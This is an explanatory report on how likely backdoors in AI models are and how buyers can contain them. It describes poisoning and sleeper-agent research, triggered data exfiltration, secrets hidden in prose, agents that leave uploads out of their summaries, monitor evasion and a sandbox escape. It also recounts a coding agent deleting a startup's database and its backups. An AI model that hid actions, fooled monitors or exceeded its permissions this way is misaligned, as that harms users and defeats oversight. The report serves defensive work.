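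Some testers hope to find hidden behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at following instructions to leave a subject out of their written reasoning, although they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. A backdoor that needs only a short calculation might therefore leave no trace in the reasoning.

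A customer can make its tests harder for the model to recognise as tests by replaying its own past work, with real documents and the usual tools, instead of using published test questions. Replayed tasks also more closely resemble the situations in which a trigger aimed at that customer would appear. If the model completes 3,000 replayed tasks without a failure, the customer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks of the same kind. This estimate does not cover triggers that have not yet occurred, such as a future date.

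## How likely is a backdoor when none has been confirmed?

Nobody knows what share of commercial models contain a backdoor. According to *Data poisoning*, a reference page from the security company Vectra AI, none of the analyst reports and surveys it draws on gives an incidence figure even for data poisoning in general. A buyer has to estimate the likelihood from the lack of confirmed cases, attackers' motives and the history of ordinary software, and informed people who do this disagree.

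Sceptics find the lack of cases reassuring. Viola Zhou, a journalist at Rest of World, reported in 2026 that nobody has publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, although American officials cite backdoors as a reason to restrict such models (summarised in Shopifreaks, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI*, 2026). Eric Hartford, who fine-tunes open models, writes in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that NIST's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek contains no evidence of backdoors either. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025), He, Xing and colleagues doubt that attackers can usually reach the training data.

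Others think a successful attack would also leave no confirmed cases. Miyazono, in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a 2025 brief for the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), argues that America's adversaries can probably plant a backdoor, and that no organisation has both the motivation and the money to solve the problem. He proposes a $250 million government pilot in which one team would try to poison American models and another would try to stop it. IAPS shares his concern, as does Forethought in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note on the danger that somebody could plant secret loyalties in advanced AI systems and use them to seize power.

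### How much the lack of cases proves

Suppose that $k$ major products contain a backdoor, and that investigators had a chance $d$ of publicly confirming each one by now. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of seeing no confirmed cases is

$$(1-d)^k$$

If $d$ is 10% and there were twenty backdoored products, the chance that none would have been confirmed is only about 12%. With a single backdoored product, it is 90%. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence that backdoors are not common in major products, but poor evidence that none exists.

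The value of $d$ is probably low, because few people have looked for backdoors in commercial models. TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on detection, ran for years, but its contests used models that the organisers had poisoned. Miyazono thinks it addressed the right problem on too small a scale and without close contact with the leading developers. Hartford's point about NIST is also weak evidence, because tests of how easily an agent obeys a malicious email are unlikely to set off a secret trigger. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which covers attacks on 18 models of 14 designs, points out that companies can deploy an open-weight model without inspecting its behaviour. Even a discovery might not count as a confirmed case. CrowdStrike's finding about DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive topics, for example, remains unexplained because nobody can show whether anyone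 intended the effect.

The claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace until it is used is partly true by definition. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* calls a backdoor "good" only if the model keeps its abilities and normal behaviour, since a model that failed ordinary checks would never go into use. Hughes, Xing and colleagues used simple fine-tuning to train a few hundred backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. Most did not show the payload without the trigger, but many had other symptoms. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed from those of cleanly fine-tuned models by −7.5 to +10 percentage points, and they became easier to jailbreak with strings unrelated to the trigger.

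Hughes and colleagues conclude that a model attacked this crudely would be unlikely to reach production. But the attacks by Hu and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues left their models' abilities largely intact. Ordinary quality checks probably stop amateur backdoors, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence against backdoors by skilled attackers.

### Whether attackers have a reason to use one

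Most attackers have easier options than backdooring a model. According to Matsuoka, most of the malicious actions observed in AI agents so far needed neither poisoned weights nor a stored rule. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a recent attack on users of AI coding tools, in which a fake extension gave the attacker an ordinary remote login to the victim's computer. Microsoft has also found web pages with buttons that offer to summarise the page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which can make the assistant remember the site as a trusted source. This requires no access to the model and little more skill than writing a web link.

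This argument is convincing for criminals who want money quickly. IAPS considered a scheme in which criminals bias the models that trading firms use and buy the favoured shares first. It judged the scheme too unpredictable, too likely to attract regulators and too much work compared with simpler financial crimes. Planting a backdoor has since become much easier, because AI agents can now do it cheaply. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some backdoors in its TrojanMaxxing experiment changed as little as 0.0003% of a model's weights. But the criminal still has to get a victim to install the model and then turn the payload into money, whereas stolen passwords already provide both access to a victim's systems and a way to make money.

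In February 2025, He et al. raised a different objection, that attackers have limited access to training. Developers filter web text for safety and quality, and they supervise the writing and labelling of post-training data. An attacker who poisons one stage has no control over the later ones, which may dilute the poison. Later experiments have weakened this objection. Hu et al. planted a backdoor in pretraining that survived every later stage. Filtering is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. IAPS imagines a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text from a training set of 100 trillion tokens. For 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each to survive, an attacker would have to get 250,000 of them collected. That is about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the total.

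That calculation borrows the figure of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues, whose backdoor only produced gibberish. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in their study, stresses in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that almost anyone can create such documents, but creating them is the easy part. However, a summary of the work by Graf and colleagues notes that it is very hard to find out exactly what entered a training set, so developers may not know what they have collected. The objection still applies to an outsider who wants a precise effect in a particular frontier model, but not to somebody who edits a finished model file or to an employee with access to the training system.

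A developer caught planting a backdoor would lose customers, and some developers already lose them on suspicion alone. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says people greatly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek models because the models come from China. These include companies that would run the models on their own machines and understand that the weights cannot send anything back to the developer.

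But the fear of losing customers does not restrain an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, and a developer under government orders may have no choice. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries while the CIA secretly owned it, at first together with West German intelligence. The two agencies rigged machines so that they could read the messages. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 because it suspected the machines were rigged. The arrest made the suspicions public, but Crypto AG stayed in business until 2018.

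A research post from Origin found no public evidence that any state gives its AI developers a ready-made backdoor. It did find that China already influences models before release. Developers submit lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and regulators test the model. This process would give officials an opportunity to ask for a backdoor as well, but it isn't evidence that they have.

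The idea that a state would save a backdoor for a crisis also has a precedent. In February 2024, American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to disrupt them in a conflict. China denies involvement. The case also supports the sceptics, because the hackers relied mainly on valid accounts and tools already in the networks.

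A backdoor is also hard to maintain for years because developers often replace their leading models within a year. The attacker would have to plant it again in each new version and risk discovery each time. A backdoor would last longer in an open-weight model built into a product that the vendor rarely updates.

### What ordinary software suggests

Attackers have planted hidden access in trusted software several times, which shows that the necessary patience and skill exist.

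| Product | Who planted the code | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion, which companies use to manage networks | Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the US government | About nine months after customers began receiving it in March 2020 | The security company FireEye, a customer, investigated a break-in to its own network |
| XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems | Somebody using the name Jia Tan, whom nobody has publicly identified | About five weeks after release in February 2024 | An engineer at Microsoft looked into logins that took half a second too long |
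| Juniper Networks firewalls | Nobody has officially established this | About three years, until December 2015 | Juniper reviewed its own code |

The Orion update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, and up to 18,000 organisations installed it. The attackers then broke into only about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies. Their use of this access exposed them, because FireEye became suspicious when somebody registered a second phone to an employee's account. In November 2020, a buyer could truthfully have said that nobody had documented a backdoor in Orion.

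The XZ case is the closest to a backdoor in a model's weights with a secret trigger. Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions and became a maintainer of the project before adding the malicious code. The code responded only to someone with a particular cryptographic key, so testing from outside would not have set it off. It reached mainly test versions of Linux before it was discovered.

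These cases include only backdoors that were discovered, so they don't show that backdoors usually come to light within a few years. They are also a limited guide to AI models, because a backdoor in a model would be harder to find and prove. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes tampering with program code as a well-understood risk. Once the engineer had noticed the slow logins, other experts could read the XZ code and establish what it did and that it was deliberate, but they could not do the same with a model's billions of weights.

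A backdoor in a model would also lack the clue that exposed XZ, which was the extra time its malicious code took to run. A model with altered weights does practically the same amount of arithmetic whether or not the trigger is present. If the payload contacts an attacker's server, it leaves the same traces as any other break-in, and a company could catch it the way FireEye did. But a payload that consists of bad advice or a subtle bug might leave no trace that anyone would think to investigate.

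IAPS also says that security tools can flag a change to code but not a poisoned behaviour. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the usual tools missed the malicious code in Orion and XZ too.

### What a passed scan is worth

How much a scan changes the probability of a backdoor depends on how likely one was before the scan. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose that 1% of a group of models contain a backdoor, and that a scan catches 70% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models.

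Out of 10,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor. The scan flags 70 of them and passes 30. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models and passes 9,405. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability with new evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.01\times 0.30}{0.01\times 0.30+0.99\times 0.95}\approx 0.3\%$$

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.01\times 0.70}{0.01\times 0.70+0.99\times 0.05}\approx 12\%$$

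A pass cuts the probability of a backdoor to about a third of its previous value. A flag raises it twelvefold, but the flagged model is still about seven times more likely to be clean than to have a backdoor. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate or choose another model, but too little evidence to accuse the supplier.

The 70% has to apply to the kind of backdoor the attacker used. An attacker can read the published method and design around it, as Khilar showed. In their benchmark paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, Hughes and colleagues assumed that the tester already knew the payload, but their best method still recovered the planted trigger only 42% of the time, and two other methods never recovered it. They concluded that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

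If the scan catches only 10% of the backdoors in use, passing it lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.95%, so the scan is hardly worth running. The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities.

| Assumed probability before the scan | After a pass, if the scan catches 70% | After a flag, if the scan catches 70% | After a pass, if the scan catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
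| 0.1% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 12% | 0.95% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 61% | 9.5% |

Even after passing the better scan, a model that started with a 10% chance of having a backdoor is more likely to have one than an unscanned model with a 1% chance. Under these assumptions, a buyer gains more by getting a model from a better source than by scanning one from a bad source. A second scanner helps only if it can catch backdoors the first one misses.

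### Which models are most likely to contain a backdoor

The evidence supports a rough ranking of model sources by how likely they are to contain a backdoor, but not a percentage for any of them. Of the four common choices, an anonymously published derivative of another model is the most likely to have a backdoor in its weights, followed by a model fine-tuned in-house on outside data, an official open-weight release and, last, a hosted frontier model.

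Anonymous derivatives are clearly the most likely to contain a backdoor, because anybody can make one and an anonymous publisher has no reputation to lose. Microsoft recommends frontier agents for spotting altered weights, but many people who download a compressed copy of a popular model never run them. Honest volunteers probably make most derivatives, so a backdoor is still unlikely in any given file.

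A company that fine-tunes a model on outside data takes on any risk in the original model plus the risk from the data, which varies widely. Some researchers argue that users usually collect this data themselves and that the sets are small enough to check. That is a fair point for a bank training a model on its own letters, but much less reassuring for a company that downloads a large set of coding examples from a stranger. If the data is carefully sourced, the fine-tuned model would be hardly riskier than the official release it started from.

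To backdoor an official open-weight release, an attacker needs to get poisoned data past the developer's filters, recruit an insider or have the developer's cooperation. The developer also has a reputation to protect. A model's country of origin is weak evidence by itself. Matsuoka treats nationality as neither evidence of a backdoor nor a category of technical risk, and recommends judging each file by its history and behaviour. State pressure is still a reason for caution. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Rest of World that companies can train the censorship out of Chinese models after release. But companies could not rely on the same training to remove a hidden backdoor.

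Hosted frontier models are the least likely of the four to have a backdoor in their weights, but only by a small margin. Outsiders face the same obstacles to planting one as with an official open-weight release, and a dishonest supplier has little use for one when it can change the service directly. This ranking applies only if the supplier trained the model itself, because some hosted products run on altered copies of somebody else's weights. It is also less certain than the other three rankings. Frontier models are the most valuable targets for a foreign state, and nobody outside the company can examine the weights, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence for them than for models that anyone can download. If the ranking covered any hidden rule in the service, including one in its instructions or its choice of model, a hosted model would be more likely to have one than an official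 open-weight release that the customer runs on its own machines.

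## What a triggered model could do, and how to limit it

A buyer who can't quantify the likelihood of a backdoor can still limit the damage. Zeng and colleagues, who planted backdoors by changing fewer than ten neurons, point out that the scale of an attack depends on the agent's permissions, however small the change to the model. A payload of a few words can download a longer program from the attacker, which then runs with all the agent's permissions. By default, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two popular open-source agent frameworks, give the agent access to a command line, the network and the user's passwords. The attacker then has roughly the same access as someone logged in remotely as that user.

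### The conditions for a leak

Matsuoka breaks the theft of data into five conditions:

$$\text{leak} = S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so a leak requires all five conditions. The model must have access to a secret ($S$), the trigger must activate the backdoor ($T$), the agent must have the authority to act ($A$), there must be an open way out ($E$), and somebody at the other end must be able to receive and decode the data ($R$). The buyer has little control over $T$ and $R$, because the attacker chooses the trigger and runs the receiving server. But the buyer decides which files the agent can read ($S$), which actions its software will carry out ($A$) and which addresses the network will connect to ($E$).

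Even a model on an isolated machine could leak secrets by hiding them in reports it writes for the company to publish. Matsuoka describes an experiment, TrojanStego, in which researchers fine-tuned models to hide 32-bit secrets in ordinary prose. A receiver who knew the code recovered them with 87% accuracy, or more than 97% by combining three outputs. Thirty-two bits is about four characters, so leaking a password would take only a few documents, but leaking a customer database would take an enormous number.

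Other kinds of damage require fewer conditions. To destroy data, a model needs permission to alter something valuable, and the owner must be unable to restore it in time. Misleading someone requires only that they rely on the model's answer.

### Back-Reveal, a measured case

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built an attack, Back-Reveal, that combines these conditions. They fine-tuned three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo and gpt-oss-20b, to respond to combinations of one to five ordinary words from a particular field. For people who stream video, one trigger was the names "OBS" and "Twitch" in the same question. The trigger could also be the name of a common drug for people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, or a term from machine-learning homework for students.

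When the trigger words appeared, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user. It then encoded this information and sent it to the attacker's server in a web request that looked like a search. It could run a real search at the same time and answer the user's question helpfully.

The agents made both of these calls in 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered tests, depending on the model, the field and trigger length. With triggers of two or more words, the agents misfired on at most 0.3% of 5,000 general questions. Those questions came from a standard collection, so they are weak evidence of how often a carer's question containing half a trigger would set off the backdoor. Scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%.

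The attacker's server could also reply with useful text that led the model to ask the user for more personal details. Zhang and Pei estimate that an attacker could collect almost eight out of ten details in five turns of conversation. They calculated this upper bound from the measured rates, assuming that the user answers every question. If the conversation has only an even chance of continuing at each turn, their estimate falls to about 2.6.

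Two filters designed to protect AI applications, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, let through 81% to 87% of these leading replies. Neither could have stopped the theft itself, because in this set-up they checked only the text coming back to the agent, and the stolen data was in the outgoing request.

All the user data was synthetic, and the agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The attack requires an agent that can both read stored personal information and send web requests to unapproved addresses. Zhang and Pei consider this combination common among people who run downloaded models themselves and less common in centrally hosted services with strict lists of permitted connections.

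### The same model in four deployments

Matsuoka compares four deployments of a compromised system. The comparison is an argument from what each system can reach, rather than an experiment.

| Deployment | What the model can reach | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only model on the company's own machine | The conversation; no tools, passwords or network | Misleading text, or a secret that a user passes on |
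| Sandboxed agent | A workspace that the company can restore; no outbound traffic and no messages to other agents | Loss of the work in that workspace |
| Networked fleet with shared memory | Broad tools, common passwords, and memory and plugins that agents can change; no independent backups | Destruction across the organisation, and reinfection of agents after repair |
| Hardened fleet | Few permissions, controlled changes to memory, filtered messages, and backups that agents cannot alter | A failure that stays within a small part of the fleet |

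The hardened fleet may still contain the backdoor. Its advantage is that several separate controls would have to fail before the damage spread.

In a fleet with shared memory, a contextual backdoor can also spread from one agent to another. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups, networked agents and more isolated ones. Before anyone removes it, each compromised networked agent compromises on average 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 isolated agents. Each compromised isolated agent compromises 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 networked agents. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, because each agent compromises fewer than one other of its own kind. Together they can, because the traffic between the groups is large enough:

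$$0.40\times 0.55 > (1-0.75)\times(1-0.45)$$

The left side is 0.22 and the right side is about 0.14. The outbreak would eventually grow by about 9% per generation. A company that checked each group separately would have judged both safe. A backdoor in a model's weights doesn't need to spread this way, because every agent that runs the altered model already contains it.

### Why a backdoor is different from an ordinary error

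Companies that use AI already accept some errors, but a backdoor can make many systems fail at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each makes a serious error on average once in 10,000 days, independently of the others. The company sees about one failure every ten days and practically never sees ten on the same day. If a shared backdoor instead makes all 1,000 agents fail together on one day in 10,000, the average is still 0.1 failures a day, but staff who could easily repair one agent have to repair 1,000 at once.

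Copies of a model tend to make the same mistake on the same input, so ordinary errors are not fully independent, but a backdoor lets somebody choose when the copies fail. Zeng and colleagues describe triggers that appear in the results of the agent's own work, such as the name of a live server. A backdoor with this kind of trigger would stay inactive until the agent reached something valuable. Someone other than the person who planted the backdoor may also set it off. Matsuoka warns that a trigger can leak, or an outsider can reconstruct it, and that it then works on every copy still in use.

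A model's past performance does not reveal whether it has a backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen models to work normally as coding agents until the computer's date reached 2026. After that, the agents uploaded the user's credentials in at least 99.6% of tests, nearly always while also completing the requested task. A customer who had used such an agent throughout 2025 would have seen almost nothing wrong.

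The agents' replies never mentioned the upload in these tests. Without the fine-tuning, the same kind of model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when the researchers put the upload in its history. The agents had learned to leave it out from training examples that never mentioned it. An agent's own summary is therefore poor evidence of what it did, and a company has to record its actions.

### Permissions, sandboxes and outbound traffic

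CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents that six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published in May 2026. In the guidance, as quoted by TinyFish, the agencies tell organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Pogorelec reports that Microsoft gave more specific advice after the Lazarus experiment, which was to give agents the fewest permissions they need, run their code in sandboxes, restrict outbound traffic and require human approval for high-impact actions.

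Limiting an agent's permissions keeps secrets and targets out of its reach. Software outside the model has to enforce the limits, since a triggered model can ignore an instruction in its prompt. Zhang and Pei suggest that no agent should be able to read private memory and send data to arbitrary addresses in the same task, though they did not test this. The main drawbacks are that someone has to decide what each task needs and that the limits prevent some tasks. Matsuoka reports that CaMeL, a system that controls where an agent's data can go, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with its security guarantee in place. An attacker can still misuse whatever permissions remain. A coding agent, for example, needs permission to write code, which also lets it write bad code.

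A sandbox protects the rest of the computer from what the agent runs. Matsuoka describes tests of AgentWorm, an attack in which one message makes an agent write malicious instructions into its own startup settings and pass them to other agents. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. In one test, warnings in the agent's prompt reduced the success rate only from 65% to 37%. With a disposable sandbox, no attack completed the full chain of infection. Yet none of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could read had the sandbox switched on. Sandboxes take effort to set up, and they cut the agent off from useful tools and files. They also have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. Even a perfect sandbox does not protect the company if its staff use harmful work that the agent produced inside it.

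Blocking outbound traffic stops stolen data from leaving and prevents a short payload from fetching a longer program. The block has to cover every kind of connection. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) found that a backdoored agent could leak a secret from a sandbox that still allowed internet name lookups, until they restricted those lookups to an approved list. A full block severely limits agents that need to install software or read documentation online. Allowing approved addresses restores some of this access, but somebody has to maintain the list, and Zhang and Pei consider such lists impractical for general web search. An approved service with many customers, such as cloud storage, might still carry data to an attacker's account. Blocking traffic also doesn't stop a triggered model from deleting local files.

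### Approval by people and checks by other systems

Human approval can stop an agent from deleting a database or changing permissions on its own, but a busy approver may miss a plausible wrong answer. In the SilentCall tests, 95% to 97% of the malicious calls came alongside the legitimate call the user wanted. Pallakonda and colleagues argue, without having measured it, that users review each call at first but start approving automatically as the results keep coming back correct. Zhang and Pei add that many agent interfaces shorten web addresses, which can hide stolen data at the end of the address.

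The volume of requests makes this worse. If an agent makes 300 calls a day and a careful decision takes 20 seconds, approving all of them takes 100 minutes. Approving only the five most dangerous takes less than two minutes. The approver can also judge those five much better, provided the screen shows the actual command instead of the agent's description of it. Someone can see that a request to delete the live database is unrelated to fixing a typo without knowing whether the rest of the agent's work is right. The objection is therefore largely correct about advice, analysis and code, but weaker about a few drastic actions whose harm is visible in the request.

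A backdoor that activates in many copies at once puts approval under more strain. Suppose 40 agents each propose the same malicious action, and each approver independently has a 90% chance of rejecting it. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.9^{40}\approx 98.5\%$$

If the attacker needs only one shared password, approval has almost certainly failed. If each agent can damage only its own project, about 36 of the 40 projects are unharmed, and the rejections give the company an early warning.

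An automatic checker does not get tired, but it should have a different origin from the agent, because a second copy of the same model may respond to the same trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each call before it runs. A small classifier rates the call, and if the rating is critical, a separate language model reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies it. The recommended version caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, with an average delay of 520 milliseconds per call. However, every malicious call contained the same upload command, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other payloads.

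In that version, the checking model and the backdoored agents both came from the Qwen family. This did no harm in the experiment because the researchers had added the backdoor in later fine-tuning, but a backdoor from the developer's own training data might have been present in both. With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as the checker, false alarms fell to 0.67%, but the average delay rose to about two seconds. Using a checker from another developer makes a shared backdoor less likely but doesn't rule it out, because different developers train on much of the same web text.

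An attacker can also design a payload around a known checker. Matsuoka cites Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. To catch wrong answers, a company can have a second model do the same task and compare the results. This roughly doubles the computing cost, and somebody has to resolve the many disagreements that arise without a backdoor.

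### Backups the agent cannot reach

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. This was an ordinary error, but a backdoor designed to destroy data could have used the same permissions. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent had an access token with broad permissions, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. One API call to the hosting company, Railway, deleted both with no confirmation step. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to more cases.

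Matsuoka recommends keeping backups under separate credentials that ordinary agents never hold, preventing agents from shortening the retention period, and storing at least one copy offline or under separate administration. The company pays for extra storage and for practice restoring the backups, and may still lose work done since the last copy. Backups cannot undo a theft, and restoring an agent's memory without checking it can bring back a contextual backdoor.

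### A coding agent with and without the limits

A hypothetical software company has 40 developers, all using a coding agent that runs the same downloaded derivative model. Somebody has planted a backdoor in the model's weights that makes the agent send out any passwords it can reach, then delete as much as it can, when the name of a live server appears.

| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
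| Trigger | The agent connects to live servers during routine work and sees the name | The agent works on a copy of the project with test data, so it rarely sees the name |
| Secrets | The developer's passwords and cloud keys | One temporary key, which allows the agent to read a single project and propose changes |
| Authority | The software runs every command immediately | Routine commands run in a sandbox; a person approves releases and major deletions |
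| Way out | Any internet address | Approved addresses only, with a record of each blocked request |
| Recovery | The same cloud keys can delete the backups | The backups belong to a separate account |

Without the limits, the first agent to read the name could give the attacker control of the live systems and destroy the backups. With them, the likely result is a damaged workspace, a blocked connection and an alert. The company could then revoke the agents' keys and stop using the model before other copies encountered the trigger.

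If each developer's agent makes 300 calls a day, a monitor that performed as well as the one in the SilentCall tests would give each developer about five false alarms and just over two and a half minutes of waiting a day. Across the company, that is about 200 false alarms a day, too many for a small security team to handle, though developers could handle their own.

The attacker could also have chosen a less noticeable payload, such as a subtle flaw in the code that checks customers' passwords. The limits on permissions and traffic would not prevent this, because writing that code is the agent's job. A human reviewer might miss the flaw. Review by a different model and security tests written without the agent's help would improve the chances of catching it, and releasing the new version to a few customers first would limit how many received the flaw. But if it passed these checks, it would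 run on customers' systems, where the company's limits on the agent would not apply.

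## How industries decide what risk is acceptable, from aviation to office work

Permissions, sandboxes and backups reduce the damage a backdoor can do, but some risk remains, and industries differ in how much they accept. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three groups. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, except in unusual circumstances. It allows tolerable risks in return for a benefit, provided those responsible keep them as low as reasonably practicable. Broadly acceptable risks are so small that HSE usually requires no further action to reduce them.

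This approach combines fixed limits on risk with comparisons of cost and benefit. A fixed limit protects people who might otherwise die because someone else wanted to save money. Below the limit, a company can weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. An aircraft maker has to meet the limit before it makes that comparison. Most offices can start with the comparison because their risks are far below any such limit.

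### Six questions that separate the sectors

- Could people die? If so, a fixed limit usually applies, and large benefits do not excuse exceeding it.
- Can the harm be undone? A company can restore a database or refund a customer, but it can't recall stolen data.
- Would a hostile state or a thief gain? A random fault is as likely in a bakery's computer as in a power station's. A hostile state would choose the power station.
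- Does an independent check exist? A pressure relief valve works whatever the AI model does. A second copy of the model may have the same backdoor.
- Would many users fail together? HSE has a separate limit for single accidents that kill 50 people or more, because society reacts to them differently.
- Who bears the loss? HSE's limit is ten times stricter for members of the public, who have a risk imposed on them, than for workers.

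The table gives typical answers.

| Use | Could people die? | Can the harm be undone? | Who would gain? | Independent check | Could many users fail together? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and industrial control | Yes | Only partly | Hostile states | Often a separate shutdown system | Yes, across a grid | The public and workers |
| Aircraft | Yes | No | Hostile states and terrorists | Backup systems and pilots | Yes, if they share a model | Passengers and crew |
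| Cars and robots | Yes | Often not | Hostile states, or someone with a grudge | Brakes, emergency stops, sometimes a driver | Yes, after a shared update | Users and bystanders |
| Software makers | Rarely, unless the product controls equipment | Usually, except for theft | Thieves and states that want to reach the customers | Code review and tests | Yes, all customers of one release | Mostly customers |
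| Customer service | Rarely | Mostly | Thieves | Limits in the payment system | Yes | The company and its customers |
| Marketing | Rarely | Mostly | Few people | Whoever approves the text | Seldom with serious results | The company |
| Office work | Rarely | Usually, except for leaks | Thieves and competitors | Whoever reads the result | Yes, if many companies use one assistant | Mostly the company |

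An organization's industry is only a rough guide to what risk is acceptable in its work. For example, the level of risk acceptable in an airline's marketing department is closer to that in other marketing departments than to that in the cockpit.

### The numerical targets

Aviation has the best-known target. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, such a failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. For a failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, the figure is one in 10 million. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in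 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, automatic train stops and guards on machinery. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* gives two sets of limits, one for systems that act only in rare emergencies and one for systems in frequent or continuous use.

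| Level | Chance of failing when an emergency occurs | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour of frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

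HSE's limit for a worker's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year, and for a member of the public it is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk of 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both. At a major industrial site, it considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if such an accident is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

HSE describes these figures as guidelines to apply with common sense. Death rates in most industries are far below the limits. In 1999/2000, the rate was 1 in 21,438 for British construction workers and 1 in 388,565 for workers in services. Risk consultants Burnup and Smith say companies widely use HSE's boundaries in their own assessments.

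The international Basel II rules set an equivalent standard for banks. They aim for a bank to hold enough capital that its losses would exceed it only once in a thousand years on average. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) covers the standard's model of credit risk, the danger that borrowers will not repay.

### Why the targets don't fit an attacker

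Engineers developed the safety targets for unintended faults. The FAA tells manufacturers to consider external events such as ice, lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. The FAA refers manufacturers to separate industry standards on security.

IEC 61508 has a similar restriction. According to itemis, a software company, the standard's probability figures apply only to random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out. Nobody can calculate a meaningful probability for a systematic fault, such as a software mistake, so the standard requires stricter development methods at the higher levels instead. A backdoor resembles a systematic fault because it is part of the design and stays until somebody changes it. Unlike a mistake, a backdoor is controlled by someone who can choose when it takes effect.

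That choice undermines the usual argument for backup systems. Suppose an aircraft has two computers, and each fails in one hour out of 100,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}=\frac{1}{10\text{ billion}}$$

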